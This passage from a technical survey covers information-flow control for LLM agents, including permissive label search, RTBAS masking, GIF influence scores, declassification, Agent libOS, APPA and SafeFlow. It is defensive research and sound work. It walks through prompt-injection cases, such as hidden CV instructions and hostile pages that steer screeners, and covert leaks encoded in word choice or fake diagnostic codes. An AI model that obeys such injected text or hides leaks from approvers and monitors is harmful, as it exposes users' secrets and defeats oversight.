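### Writing the answer again from fewer documents

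Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, test whether the model could have given the same answer without its most restricted documents. Six of the authors also worked on FIDES. Their method works as follows:

1. The system runs the model on the request and all the documents, and keeps the answer as a draft.
2. It computes the join of the documents' labels and tries labels that are more permissive. For each trial label, it keeps only the documents at or below that label and measures how likely the model would be to write the same draft from them.
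3. If the draft is still nearly as likely, the system accepts the trial label and looks for an even more permissive one. Otherwise it stops searching in that direction.
4. It chooses one of the most permissive labels it has accepted, runs the model again on the documents that label allows, and returns the new answer with that label. It discards the draft.

The measure of likelihood is perplexity. For a draft $y$ of $n$ tokens, a request $x$ and a set of documents $C$, it is

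$$PP(y \mid x, C) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, C, y_{<i})\right)^{-1/n}$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model assigned every token a probability of 1. At a perplexity of 8, its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among eight equally likely tokens. The system accepts a trial label if removing the documents raises the perplexity by at most a tolerance $\lambda$, which Siddiqui and colleagues set at 0.2 in their experiment with agents.

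As an invented example, suppose a 40-token bug report includes the database password, which takes up eight tokens. The report has a perplexity of 1.3 when the model can see the configuration file. Without the file, the model might give each password token a probability of 1 in 10,000, which would raise the perplexity to about 1.3 × 10,000^(8/40), or 8.2. That is far above the tolerance, so the file's label stays. If the report only described a timeout, removing the file might raise the perplexity from 1.3 to 1.35, and the label could drop to "everyone".

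In the ten-step session, this would probably remove the refusals at steps 4, 7, 8 and 9. The result at step 5 would depend on the port number in the file. If it were the database's standard port, the public manual would make the draft likely enough without the file. If it were an unusual port, the restriction would stay in place.

The system searches over labels, not over every subset of documents. If two web pages are both untrusted, dropping only one would not improve the label, so the system never tries it. With two labels, it needs only one trial. Zhong and colleagues estimate 16 to 64 extra model calls for a typical set of four to six levels, but that estimate applies only if the labels can combine in many incomparable ways. If each level is stricter than the one below it, the search stops at the first level that fails.

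Stopping early could miss a better label, because the method assumes that adding documents never makes the draft less likely, but irrelevant documents sometimes distract a model. The chosen label would then be stricter than necessary, but still safe.

### Two variants and a baseline

In the prompt-based variant, the model reads the documents as part of its prompt, as most agents do. Each trial label therefore requires another model call. The other variant uses a *k*-nearest-neighbour language model, which combines two sets of probabilities:

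$$p(y \mid x, C) = \gamma\, p_{k\mathrm{NN}}(y \mid x, C) + (1-\gamma)\, p_{\mathrm{LM}}(y \mid x)$$

The language model computes $p_{\mathrm{LM}}$ without reading the documents. The other term, whose weight is set by $\gamma$, comes from searching the documents for passages similar to the current text and checking what followed them. Since only the search depends on the documents, the system can test many subsets of the documents with only one extra call to the language model per query.

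Siddiqui and colleagues compared both with introspection, which means asking the model which documents influenced its answer. They used two sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. In a synthetic test, each question came with 14 documents containing invented social security numbers and birth dates. Each document had its own label, giving about 16,000 possible combinations, and the method had to find all the smallest sets that answered the question.

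The test of agents used 40 handwritten conversations in which a search tool returned documents from trusted and untrusted sources. In 20 of the conversations, the trusted documents were enough to answer the question, so the label could improve.

| Method | Model size | Synthetic questions with exactly the right labels | Agent conversations with an improved label, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based | 7 billion parameters | 85.9% | 17 |
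| Prompt-based | 70 billion | 85.9% | 19 |
| *k*-nearest-neighbour | 7 billion | 53.1% | no figure |
| *k*-nearest-neighbour | 70 billion | 57.8% | no figure |
| Introspection | 7 billion | 1.6% | 9 |
| Introspection | 70 billion | 12.7% | 16 |

The paper's headline claim, that the method assigns a more permissive label in "more than 85%" of cases, comes from the 17 and 19 successes in the last column. It applies only to conversations where an improvement was possible. The sample is also small, so with 17 successes in 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. When Siddiqui and colleagues supplied the correct answer instead of the model's own draft, the method improved all 20 labels, which suggests that poor drafts caused the failures.

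Results were weaker on longer text. In a test with pairs of reliable and fake news articles, the smaller model improved the label for 57% of the 647 questions where a better label was possible. In about 23% of the cases where the method proposed a better label, it had dropped an article that the answer needed.

### Why the second answer can have the smaller label

Such mistakes make answers worse, but the label is still correct. The model writes the final answer from only the request and the permitted documents, so applying the ordinary join rule to that smaller context gives the smaller label, whether or not the likelihood test was accurate.

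The password example shows why this is necessary. In a 1,000-token report, the same eight password tokens would raise the perplexity from 1.3 to only about 1.4, because the formula averages over the whole text. That is within the tolerance, so the system would accept a public label for a draft that contained the password. But the system never releases the draft, only the new report, which the model writes without having read the configuration file. The model could therefore include the password only by guessing it.

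The same argument covers hostile documents. An injected instruction in an untrusted page might make the test give the wrong result, but it can't affect the content of an answer that the model writes without that page. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could plant distracting text that stops the label from improving, making the agent less useful.

AgentKernel uses a similar search with a tolerance $\lambda$, but none of its five steps rewrites the memory from the permitted segments. If the search wrongly drops a source, text derived from it can stay in the memory under a label that is too permissive.

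### What the choice of documents can reveal

Regenerating the answer protects its content, but the choice of label still depends on the restricted documents, because the system chooses the label by comparing the smaller context with a draft based on the full context.

Suppose the draft report at step 5 mentions the port number. If the file uses the standard port, the system drops the file, rewrites the report from public documents and posts it. If the port is unusual, the file's label stays and the check blocks the post. An outsider who knows how the system works and that the developer asked for a report can tell whether the port is standard by watching the tracker. Although the text of the post comes only from public documents, the decision to post it depends on the file. This is an implicit flow, so the method does not satisfy noninterference.

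Each choice leaks little information. A choice between two outcomes leaks at most one bit, and a choice among *k* outcomes leaks at most $\log_2 k$ bits. But these leaks can add up over a long session, and some secrets are only one bit long.

Siddiqui and colleagues mention a shortcut that would also close this channel. If the system knows in advance which label the output needs, it can skip the search and retrieve only documents at or below that label. An agent would then always write public posts from public documents, whatever the configuration file contained. But the system would no longer find out whether the missing documents mattered, so it might post a poor report. The decision to write a public post would also have to be based on public data, or the same problem would arise one step earlier.

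### RTBAS: masking before the agent acts

RTBAS (Robust Tool-Based Agent System), which Zhong and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, selects the relevant text before the agent writes its final output. The history consists of labelled regions, such as an email or one field of a tool result. Before each step, a screener picks the regions that the next message or tool call needs, and the system computes the join of their labels. It then masks every region whose label is not at or below that join, and the agent writes its next output from what is left. If the output is a tool call that violates the policy, the system asks the user.

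Suppose the screener decides that the licence question at step 9 needs only the licence. The join is then "everyone", so the system masks the configuration file and everything else marked "team". The answer can go to the public tracker without approval.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that takes the history, with its regions numbered, and lists those it classifies as relevant. The other uses attention scores, which estimate how much less likely an output would become if a given input token were missing. The agent first writes a preliminary message. A small open model then computes the scores for that message, because the agent in the experiments was GPT-4o, whose internal values are not available to outsiders. Finally, a small neural network uses the scores to classify each region as relevant or not.

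On the AgentDojo benchmark, RTBAS prevented every attack that violated the policy. With the language-model screener, it completed less than 1% fewer user tasks than an undefended agent under attack and 10% fewer without attacks. With the attention screener, it completed 3% fewer under attack and 7.4% fewer without. The tests skipped calls that would have needed approval, so RTBAS could probably have completed more tasks if a user had answered the prompts.

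RTBAS did much worse on the Slack tasks than on average, completing only 22% with the language-model screener and 33% with the attention-based one. Many of these tasks, like some of the banking tasks in the FIDES tests, tell the agent to act on what it reads, so no correct screener could remove the untrusted label. Zhong and colleagues think such tasks should require approval.

For confidentiality, they wrote 37 tasks involving shopping, payments and flight bookings. A system that asked about every tool call interrupted the user unnecessarily in 11 tasks, against three with the language-model screener and six with attention. Both screeners also failed to ask in four tasks where they should have. (The paper's definitions of its two error rates appear to be reversed, so these counts follow its discussion of the results.)

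The attention screener is less convincing on closer inspection. Training it on 40 labelled AgentDojo cases and then testing it on AgentDojo may have inflated its results. In the privacy tasks, it identified exactly the right categories of private data for 57.3% of tool calls, compared with 56.7% for simply assuming that every call leaked everything. The language-model screener was right for 70%. Either screener roughly doubled the time and cost of AgentDojo's banking tasks.

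Zhong and colleagues say that a screener's mistakes cannot compromise security. This is true of the masked content because, as with regeneration, the model that writes the tool call has not seen it. The claim is less clearly true of the choice of what to mask, because the screener reads the whole history, including hostile pages.

Suppose a confidential team file contains a rule against posting about the database while an incident is under investigation. Normally the screener would mark the file as relevant, and the system would refuse a public post because of the file's label. But a hostile page might cause the screener to mark both the file and the page as irrelevant. The system would then mask both, and the agent would post without seeing the rule. The system would treat the call as trusted and public, even though the page helped cause it.

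Like FIDES, RTBAS offers a guarantee that depends on the labels. In one AgentDojo case, an injection appeared in text that the user had written, so RTBAS did not track it. By default, RTBAS treats regions without labels as public and trusted. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest defaulting to the most restrictive label instead.

### Measuring influence in bits

Both approaches make a yes-or-no decision about each document or region. *GIF* (Geometric Information Flow; Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how strongly each stretch of text influences an output.

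A model converts each input token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. GIF measures how much the probabilities of the next token would change if someone made small random changes to the embeddings of one passage. The more the probabilities move, the more someone who saw the output could infer about those changes, and the more the output reveals about the passage. The measure is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from observing another.

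Computing it exactly would take too long for a large model. GIF therefore treats the model, for very small changes, as a linear channel with random noise. The information that passes through such a channel has a simple formula:

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\det(I_s + \tau AA^{\top})$$

The matrix $A$ describes how far the output moves for a change in each direction, $\tau$ is the variance of the changes, and $I_s$ is the identity matrix. For a single direction with sensitivity $a$, the formula reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\tau a^2)$, which gives zero bits when $a$ is zero and one bit when $\tau a^2$ is 3.

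In the main example for GIF, an agent screens job applications under instructions that require five years of professional experience with Python and machine learning. An applicant with two years of JavaScript has hidden an instruction in his CV to recommend him anyway, at a salary of $200,000, and the agent complies. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the remaining text. A policy can treat it as a violation when the applicant's text has more influence than the employer's criteria, as it does here. These numbers measure sensitivity to small changes, so they don't mean that 82 bits of the CV appear in the answer.

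Štorek and colleagues tested GIF on three benchmarks, including AgentDojo, with six open models. They report that it found nearly all the harmful flows and consistently did better than attention-based methods. A system that flagged everything would also find the harmful flows, so they passed the flagged text to a small language model that judged whether each flow was a violation. This combination matched or beat GPT-5.5 judging alone on a combined score for missed flows and false alarms, at up to 81 times lower token cost. Measurements from small models also transferred to models up to 200 times larger, which could make GIF usable with commercial models whose internals are closed.

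A computer-checked proof shows that GIF does not underestimate the true flow, but only for very small changes to a given prompt, and an attacker can replace whole sentences. Mutual information also can't exceed the uncertainty of the output. If a model gives "yes" a 99.9% probability of being the next word and "no" the remaining 0.1%, the flow into that word is at most about 0.01 bits, even if a different web page would have reversed those probabilities. The proof therefore still holds if GIF gives a very low score to a page that determined the answer.

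The good test results suggest that GIF often catches attacks anyway, but they don't guarantee that it will catch attacks that aren't in the benchmarks. When GIF uses a small substitute model, the proof does not cover the larger model that acts. An attacker may also be able to mislead the language model that judges the flagged text. RTBAS could use GIF as a screener and mask restricted text that scores low. Even if a score was wrong, the masked text would then not enter the output, although the choice of what to mask could still carry information.

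### Soft labels

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing fixed labels with soft ones, which would record how much information an output carries about each labelled input. A bug report might then carry 0.5 bits from the configuration file and 20 bits from the public manual, instead of the single label "team". GIF supplies measurements of roughly this kind. The position paper presents soft labels as a research direction, along with tracing the computation inside the model and measuring how an agent's actions change when an input is removed. Decay also makes restrictions a matter of degree, but it loosens them as time passes, whether or not the data still influences the agent.

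A soft label needs a rule for combining amounts. Joining the same label a hundred times changes nothing, but small leaks add up. In the worst case, a hundred posts that each revealed half a bit about a password would reveal 50 bits, enough to determine eight random characters from a set of 64. A system would have to keep a running total for each secret, within and across sessions, and eventually refuse further posts, so label creep would return, though more slowly.

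The number of bits also doesn't measure how much harm a flow can do. In the example from Garby and colleagues, the word "rich!" reveals one bit about a bank balance, which may be all the attacker wants. One bit of influence from an untrusted invoice is enough to determine whether an agent pays it. A hard label would stop both flows, but a soft label would stop them only if its threshold were below one bit, which would probably also stop many harmless actions. A threshold can guarantee protection against hostile input only if the measurement is valid for text chosen by an attacker, and GIF's proof doesn't cover such text.

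## Deliberate release: declassification and endorsement

The methods in the last section lower a label when the restricted input turns out not to affect the output. They can't lower the label at step 5 of the ten-step session, because the bug report uses the port number from the configuration file. "Team" is the right label, but the developer wants the report to be public. Before it can be published, someone has to decide that the port number may be released.

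Declassification means deliberately lowering the confidentiality label on data, or permitting its release despite the label. Endorsement, the counterpart for integrity, means deliberately raising the label on untrusted data so that the system may use it as trusted. For example, a developer endorses a web page when she reads it herself and tells the agent to follow its advice.

Ordinary programs need such exceptions too. Sabelfeld and Sands (2009), in *Declassification*, give the example of a login program, which reveals something about the password even when it rejects a guess, because the user learns that the guess was wrong. Noninterference forbids this, so a login program's designer has to permit some release. An attacker might then extract more through the exception than the designer intended.

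### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands sort release policies by what information the program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when.

A policy about *what* can name the part of a secret that may leave. Suppose only the port number may become public, and let $P(f)$ be everything the public sees when the configuration file is $f$. The policy is then

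$$\mathrm{port}(f_1) = \mathrm{port}(f_2) \;\Rightarrow\; P(f_1) = P(f_2)$$

Any two files with the same port must lead to the same public result, so an outsider can learn nothing about the file except the port. Without the condition on the left, the formula is plain noninterference. A policy can also limit how many bits of information are released, regardless of which bits they are.

*Who* controls a release matters because an attacker may steer one that satisfies the policy on what may be released. In one of Sabelfeld and Sands's examples, a shop may reveal up to four digits of a credit card number for its purchase log. An attacker who can choose the digits can ask for different ones at each purchase and collect the whole number.

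Policies about *where* confine release to certain parts of the system, for instance by sending all outgoing secrets through one component that the designers have checked. Policies about *when* tie release to an event, such as the arrival of a payment, or require that an attacker could not compute the secret in feasible time. A rule that lifts a restriction after an hour is also a *when* policy, and it does not specify what is released, who controls the release, or where in the system it happens.

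### Robust declassification

Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, proposed that an attacker must not be able to influence what a program releases or whether it releases anything, which rules out the credit card attack. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic (2006), in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, later worked out this condition for a small programming language.

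Let $P(f, w)$ be everything the public sees when the configuration file is $f$ and the web page is $w$. Leaving aside runs that never finish, the release is robust if, for all files and all pages,

$$P(f_1, w) = P(f_2, w) \;\Rightarrow\; P(f_1, w') = P(f_2, w')$$

If outsiders cannot tell two files apart when the page is harmless, they must not be able to when it is hostile. Someone who rewrites the page then learns no more than someone who only watches. A reviewer therefore needs to check only what the program releases when nobody attacks it.

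Myers and colleagues enforce the condition by requiring that the decision to declassify depend only on trusted data and that the data being declassified also be trusted. The login program shows why the second requirement is necessary. An attacker who controls its inputs could make it compare his guess with some other secret instead of the password, and the program would then declassify a result its designers never meant to release.

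Many agents ask their user for permission before they publish anything, but this doesn't guarantee robust declassification, because a hostile page can still influence what the user approves. Suppose an agent reads a configuration file and a page, drafts a bug report, and shows the draft to the developer. If the page is harmless, the draft describes a timeout and is the same whatever password the file contains, and the developer approves it. A hostile page might contain an instruction to add a "diagnostic code" computed from the connection settings. If the agent obeys, the draft still looks like a normal bug report and the developer approves it, but the code changes with the password, so the post leaks information about it.

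A suspicious developer might reject any draft with an unexplained code in it, but no reader could notice a leak through word choice. For example, the page could tell the agent to call the fault "persistent" if the password starts with a letter and "recurring" if it doesn't.

The developer arguably endorses the draft by approving it. Myers and colleagues allow for endorsement with a weaker property, qualified robustness, which treats an endorsed value as if it could have been anything. Their example is a shop that sells confidential information and lets an untrusted customer choose between two items. The shop accepts either choice as long as the customer pays, but the developer cares which text she publishes, so the weaker property gives her little protection.

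*Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (Cecchetti, 2025) restates a test from earlier work, which says that lowering a label is secure only if everyone who can influence the data can also read it. The draft fails this test because whoever wrote the web page influenced the draft but is not allowed to read the configuration file.

A robust version is possible but less convenient. The developer states in her original request, before the agent reads the page, that the report may include the port number. Ordinary code copies the port from the file into the post, and a model that has never seen the file writes the rest. A hostile page can still affect the wording, but it can't change what leaves the file. The program would also have to post the port regardless of what the page contained, since otherwise an attacker could use the page to control whether the release happens.

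### Changing a label or permitting one release

Once someone approves a release, the system can carry it out in two ways. It can change the label, so that the data or the whole context counts as public from then on, or it can allow one call and leave the label unchanged.

In the ten-step session, the check first blocks a public call at step 4, the search. If the developer responds by relabelling the context "everyone", the agent never asks for permission again, even at step 5, the only call that takes anything from the configuration file. If she permits only the search, the secret stays protected, but she gets four more requests that afternoon.

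Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, chooses the second way and makes the permission very narrow. Agent libOS is a runtime layer between an agent and the files, tools and services it uses. It labels data by sensitivity, trust and integrity, and keeps a register of destinations that the model cannot edit. Each entry sets the highest sensitivity that the destination may receive. For data that is sensitive but within that limit, the runtime can ask a person for an exact release, which it ties to:

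- the process and the operation that asked for it
- the destination, and the version of the register that describes it
- a digest of the payload, which is a short code that changes if the text changes
- the versions of the source files, and their labels
- the limits set for the current task, and the state of the target where that matters
- a deadline

The process can use the release once and cannot pass it on. If the developer approves the bug report and the agent then corrects a comma, the digest no longer matches and the agent has to ask for approval again. The same happens if somebody edits the configuration file after the approval but before the process uses the release.

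To handle network failures, the runtime also reserves the release before sending. If it can establish that the call never started, it may make the release available again. If the connection broke and the runtime can't tell whether the post went out, it counts the release as used and does not retry automatically, since a retry might publish the report twice.

The source keeps its label, so the runtime checks the next payload separately. Lowering the label itself requires a separate administrative permission for that object, which the model's memory tools cannot request. An operation can also require a minimum integrity, which no release can waive. If the tracker's operation had such a minimum, the runtime would refuse a post tainted by the web page even if the developer had approved disclosing the port.

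Zhang ran 33 scripted tasks through the full runtime. All succeeded, and the runtime allowed no unauthorised effects and refused no permitted ones. Because scripts chose the actions, these runs test the enforcement code and provide little evidence about models or approvers. Another 12 runs with a real model were also safe and completed their tasks.

The exact release guarantees that the text sent is the text the developer approved, but it doesn't establish who shaped that text. Zhang does not claim to prevent untrusted data from changing an agent's plan, so without an integrity minimum, a post containing a disguised password could receive a valid exact release.

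### APPA: recovering from a refusal

Most of the systems so far focus on deciding whether a call may run. *APPA* (Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra; Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on what an agent can do after a refusal. Its labels, like those in the running example, consist of a set of permitted readers and a level of trust.

Besides the label, APPA keeps an event log of what the agent's tools have successfully done. A policy can require that an event has already happened, such as a legal clearance before the agent emails a contract, or that it has not happened yet, so that the agent sends an announcement only once. The log excludes failed calls. It also excludes calls with an unclear outcome, which weakens the once-only rule because the agent could send a second email if the first went out but its confirmation was lost.

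When a tool returns a result without a label, Microsoft's framework treats it as public, while APPA records the label as unknown and lets the agent continue. The context then has a partial label, which consists of the part already established and a list of unresolved sources. When a later call depends on the missing part, APPA runs a registered procedure, called a cast, to assign a real label. If no cast applies, the call fails. An agent that had read an unlabelled configuration file could therefore keep working on the fault, but it could not post in public until a cast had established who may read the file. Each cast has a limit on how permissive its label can be, but a label that is too permissive within that limit would still cause a leak.

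APPA checks each call twice. Before the call, it works out the label the context would have afterwards. This matters for tools that read and send in one step, such as one in the evaluation that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside address. A check of the current label alone would not detect the problem until the email had been sent. After the call, APPA checks the actual result before it enters the context, in case it doesn't match the tool's declaration.

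The first check also gives an early warning. When the coding agent asks to read the configuration file at minute 0, APPA notices that the set of readers would shrink from everyone to the team. The agent must either accept this explicitly or find another way. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that if a call fails because of its readers or its trust level, no further reading can repair it, since labels only tighten. It is much easier to deal with the problem before the file is in the context. The main routes are:

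| Route | In the running example | Label of the main context |
|---|---|---|
| Meet a missing requirement | The agent records the planned release first, if the policy demands it | not loosened |
| Clean the data | A registered program removes the password before the model sees the file | follows the label of the cleaned text |
| Use a child branch | A temporary copy of the agent reads the file | unchanged unless the main agent takes back restricted data |
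| Obtain a ruling | An approver allows this exact post | unchanged |

A child branch starts with the main agent's conversation and its current label. If it started with a clean label, an agent could remove a secret's label by opening a branch. The branch can return an ordinary labelled value or one in a predefined form, such as a number within a range or an item from a list. As with the constrained output of the quarantined model in FIDES, a hijacked branch can still choose a false answer from the list. Whoever writes the policy has to decide whether to trust the answer and who may read it. Abandoning a branch doesn't undo anything it did in the outside world.

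A ruling is APPA's version of the exact release. It covers one call exactly as the system will send it, and changes neither the label nor the record of past events. The approver can be a person, a fixed rule or another language model, and the policy sets in advance what each may approve. An attacker who controls the model completely still can't forge a ruling or exceed those limits, but may be able to persuade an approver to make a bad decision within them.

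### How APPA performed

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks, and on Bench-Corp, 20 office scenarios they wrote themselves. In one scenario the agent checks a confidential personnel file and then sends a routine email to the whole company, which an agent with a single permanent label could not do. They ran three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash), each with a standard prompt and with one that encouraged it to follow instructions found in data. The table gives the range over the six combinations of model and prompt.

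| Configuration | AgentThreatBench: tasks completed | AgentThreatBench: attacks succeeded | Bench-Corp: tasks completed | Bench-Corp: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 83–98% | 12–67% | 88–93% | 30–38% |
| APPA | 64–77% | 0% | 87–91% | 0% |
| FIDES, label tracking | 56–74% | 0–31% | 36–45% | 26–35% |
| FIDES, with hidden variables | 24–74% | 0–25% | 36–46% | 27–35% |

On Bench-Corp, APPA stopped every attack with almost no loss in completed tasks. On AgentThreatBench, its task completion rate was 14 to 28 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's. Some of that drop comes from the scoring, because three tasks require an exact phrase that APPA's structured answers did not contain.

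APPA's recovery routes provide most of its usefulness, and the best evidence is how many fewer tasks it completes without them. With GPT-5.6 Luna on Bench-Corp, APPA completed 88% of the tasks, compared with 56.5% without child branches and 35% without the suggested remedies. No attack succeeded in any of these versions, so the checks alone provided the security.

The comparison with FIDES deserves much less weight. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves, using Microsoft's framework, and those policies did not express several things Bench-Corp tests, such as exact recipients, the order of steps and once-only release. They also describe Bench-Corp as designed together with APPA's mechanisms. It is impressive that no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, but the runs repeat 44 task designs, and an attacker who studied APPA might find a different attack that works.

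They left out AgentDojo, the benchmark behind most of the figures in the earlier sections, partly because current models resist its attacks without a defence. GPT-5.6 Luna, with no defence, fell for no attacks in 160 workspace runs, compared with 31% for GPT-4o. A defence tested there with a recent model may therefore show zero successful attacks without having blocked any. Most AgentDojo tasks also end once the agent has read something and acted on it, so they don't test whether it can still work afterwards.

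### SafeFlow: release by rule

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to make the release decision. It protects groups of agents that divide a task, where one agent may fetch a secret, a second reword it and a third send it, without any single step looking suspicious. It marks protected sources such as credentials, follows the marks through the agents' messages, and holds back irreversible actions until it has reconstructed the whole workflow.

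By default, SafeFlow blocks any external transmission that protected data reaches. It releases other held actions only if they are necessary for the assigned task and their target is authorised. A model may supply evidence, but its explanation cannot clear a taint. This is sensible because a hijacked agent can always claim that the task requires it to send a password.

Across four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%, while agents completed 89–92% of harmless tasks, compared with 94–97% without it. When attackers disguised their requests with known jailbreak techniques, 19–32% of attacks succeeded. The rules are deterministic, but a language model helps produce the labels and reconstruct the context to which the rules apply, so an error in either can lead to a wrong verdict.

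SafeFlow never interrupts the developer and makes no exceptions for her. Its default rules would block the bug report containing the port number because that number comes from a protected file. The report could be published only if someone had written a release rule before the run began.

### The cost of asking a person

Human approval handles the cases that nobody foresaw, but it depends on the approver's attention. Zhong and colleagues warned that people answer constant prompts carelessly, a problem usually called approval fatigue. Kravchenko and colleagues state that mandatory approvals cause it, but leave its study to future work. They cite a 2013 field study of browser security warnings by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, but responding to a browser warning is rather different from deciding whether an agent's bug report is safe to publish.

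The agent experiments described so far count approval requests but don't measure how well people answer them. Kolluri and colleagues measured how many tasks an agent finished without asking, and Zhong and colleagues measured how many of its questions were unnecessary. Neither study measured how likely a tired developer is to approve one bad request among twenty good ones. An approval step therefore shouldn't count as a reliable barrier merely because a person takes part in it.

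Narrow requests limit the harm from a careless answer. A mistaken exact release in Agent libOS discloses one text to one destination, whereas a mistaken relabelling exposes everything the agent sends afterwards. A narrow request can also be easier to judge. A reviewer can assess "Publish port 5433 from the configuration file on the public tracker?" in a few seconds, while a 300-word draft takes minutes and may contain something the reviewer misses.

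But narrow permissions make requests more frequent. Four of the five requests in the ten-step session are harmless, so the developer has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. A hostile page can make this worse by causing the agent to make many trivial requests before the harmful one.

Keeping restricted data out of the main context would help more. In APPA, the agent could open a child branch that reads the configuration file, writes the report and asks for one ruling to post it. The main agent would never take on the "team" label, so it could search the tracker, publish the readme and answer the licence question without asking. The developer would see one request instead of five, the one that needs her judgement. That branch should not read the web page, or the page's author would again influence the text she is asked to approve.

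## What it means for a label to weaken with time

In the previous section, a person or a prepared rule had to decide about each release. When a label weakens with time, the system instead relaxes the restriction once enough seconds, steps or years have passed, without anyone reviewing the text. In the ten-step session, this could spare the developer several of her five approval requests. But people who propose decay can mean quite different things by it, and some of those meanings apply to far less data than others.

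### Three reasons to relax a label

Suppose an agent has read the configuration file and wants to post something in public at a later time $t$. The expected harm of allowing the post is

$$R(t) = p(t) \times H(t)$$

where $p(t)$ is the probability that the post reveals something from the file and $H(t)$ is the harm if it does. Three different arguments could show that this product falls as time passes:

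- Falling sensitivity: the data has become less harmful to reveal, for instance because an embargo has lifted or an administrator has changed the password. This lowers $H$.
- Falling retention: the process that read the data is less likely to still hold it or to send it anywhere. This lowers $p$.
- Weakening evidence: an old read is a poorer sign that a later action is a leak, because by then the process is probably working on something else. This lowers an observer's estimate of $p$, even if the process still holds the data.

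Evidence can weaken while retention stays the same, as at step 9 of the ten-step session, where the agent answers a stranger's question about a licence. The password is still in the context, so retention has not fallen. But the agent read the file eight steps earlier and the answer is about a licence, so a reviewer with time to check only one public call would do better to check the bug report at step 5.

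An attacker can undermine some of these arguments more easily than others. Nobody can make a replaced password work again, but an attacker who controls a process can make it retain a secret, and one who knows that a monitor stops checking after an hour can delay the attack until then. Arguments from retention and evidence are therefore much safer for a process that nobody is trying to manipulate.

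The reason a label weakens also determines what the system may do. If the data is no longer sensitive, every copy can lose its label. If one process has erased the data, only that process can lose its label, because the file on disk is as secret as before. Weak evidence justifies checking less often, but not treating the data as public.

### A password, earnings, a diagnosis and a genome

A database password works until an administrator rotates it (replaces it with a new one), no matter how old it is. After that, revealing the old password is usually harmless, unless someone also uses it elsewhere or the new one follows the same pattern. The label in the running example covers the whole configuration file, including a port number that rotation doesn't change. A system that removed the "team" label at rotation would therefore release the port number too.

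Passwords are also the strongest example of falling retention. Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar, in *Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics* (2020), point out that long-running programs normally use passwords and keys quickly and then erase them from memory, or at least keep them out of their output. Well-written conventional programs do this, but an agent's context normally keeps the text of the password or key.

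A company's earnings are secret until the company announces them and public a moment later. They don't become less sensitive as the announcement approaches. Suppose an agent reads the figures 30 days ahead and their label has a half-life of ten days. The day before the announcement, the label has only about 13% of its strength left, although the figures are still secret. It still has about 12% the day after, when anyone can read the figures in a newspaper.

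Nothing comparable happens to a medical diagnosis unless the patient chooses to disclose it. A broken wrist may matter to nobody after a year, while a psychiatric diagnosis could damage someone's job prospects decades later. A system that labels a record only as "medical" has no basis for choosing a decay rate. Falling retention can still apply, because a billing program that has cleared a record from its memory can no longer reveal it. It would be reasonable to lift the restriction on the program but keep it on the record.

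A person can't replace their genome the way they can replace a password. The genome may even become more sensitive over time, because researchers keep learning to interpret more of it and because it reveals information about the person's relatives, including children not yet born. For a genome, only $p$ can fall, and even a small $p$ adds up over many messages. If each public message has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing the data, the chance over 1,000 messages is nearly 10%.

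The password and the earnings lose their sensitivity at an event, the genome stays sensitive, and the diagnosis loses its sensitivity at a rate nobody knows. None of the four follows a smooth curve with a half-life that someone could state in advance. Such a curve more naturally describes retention or evidence.

### Automatic declassification of government records

Governments sometimes let secrecy lapse by date. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2010) required American records of permanent historical value to be declassified automatically once they were more than 25 years old, "whether or not the records have been reviewed". This happened on 31 December of the 25th year after a record's creation, so a document from March 1990 would normally have been declassified at the end of 2015.

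The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* explains that the official who first classifies information sets a date for its declassification, generally up to 25 years ahead. Many documents had an earlier date. If the official sets no date, the information loses its classification after ten years.

Agencies could keep some records secret for longer. According to the National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification*, an agency head could exempt specific information on any of nine grounds if its release would be expected to damage national security. The agency head had to notify a review panel. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) set out a procedure for exempting records at 50 years in extraordinary cases, with the panel's approval. Even so, the White House's *21st Century Government* page described the order as the first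 to establish that no record may remain classified indefinitely.

In practice, such deadlines have not always led to automatic release. David's *Can We Finally See Those Records?* examines the programme President Clinton set up in 1995 to release huge numbers of records dating back to the Second World War. Later orders postponed its deadlines and added grounds for exemption, and relatively few high-level records reached the public.

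The scheme has two features that a single timer on every label would lack. The official who applies the label knows what the document contains when choosing its expiry date, and information that does not age can be exempted, as a genome would need to be. Automatic release after 25 years deals with the records that nobody gets round to reviewing, which are the government's form of label creep. Releasing them unread is risky, but many secrets have lost their value by then. A designer who gives an agent's labels a lifetime of one hour has much less reason to expect the information to have lost its value when they expire.

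### Expiring permissions and expiring labels

Time limits are common in computer security, but most apply to permissions. For example, the exact releases in Agent libOS have a deadline. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) favour short-lived credentials, which a system issues only when a particular action needs them.

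Surapani and colleagues describe two ways in which a credential's time limit can fail to fit the task. The credential may expire mid-task, so that the agent has to obtain it again, or it may stay valid after the task is complete, leaving the agent with authority it no longer needs. A time limit alone also isn't enough, because a call that is valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth. The paper's possible defences therefore include limits on the number of uses and revocation when a stated event occurs.

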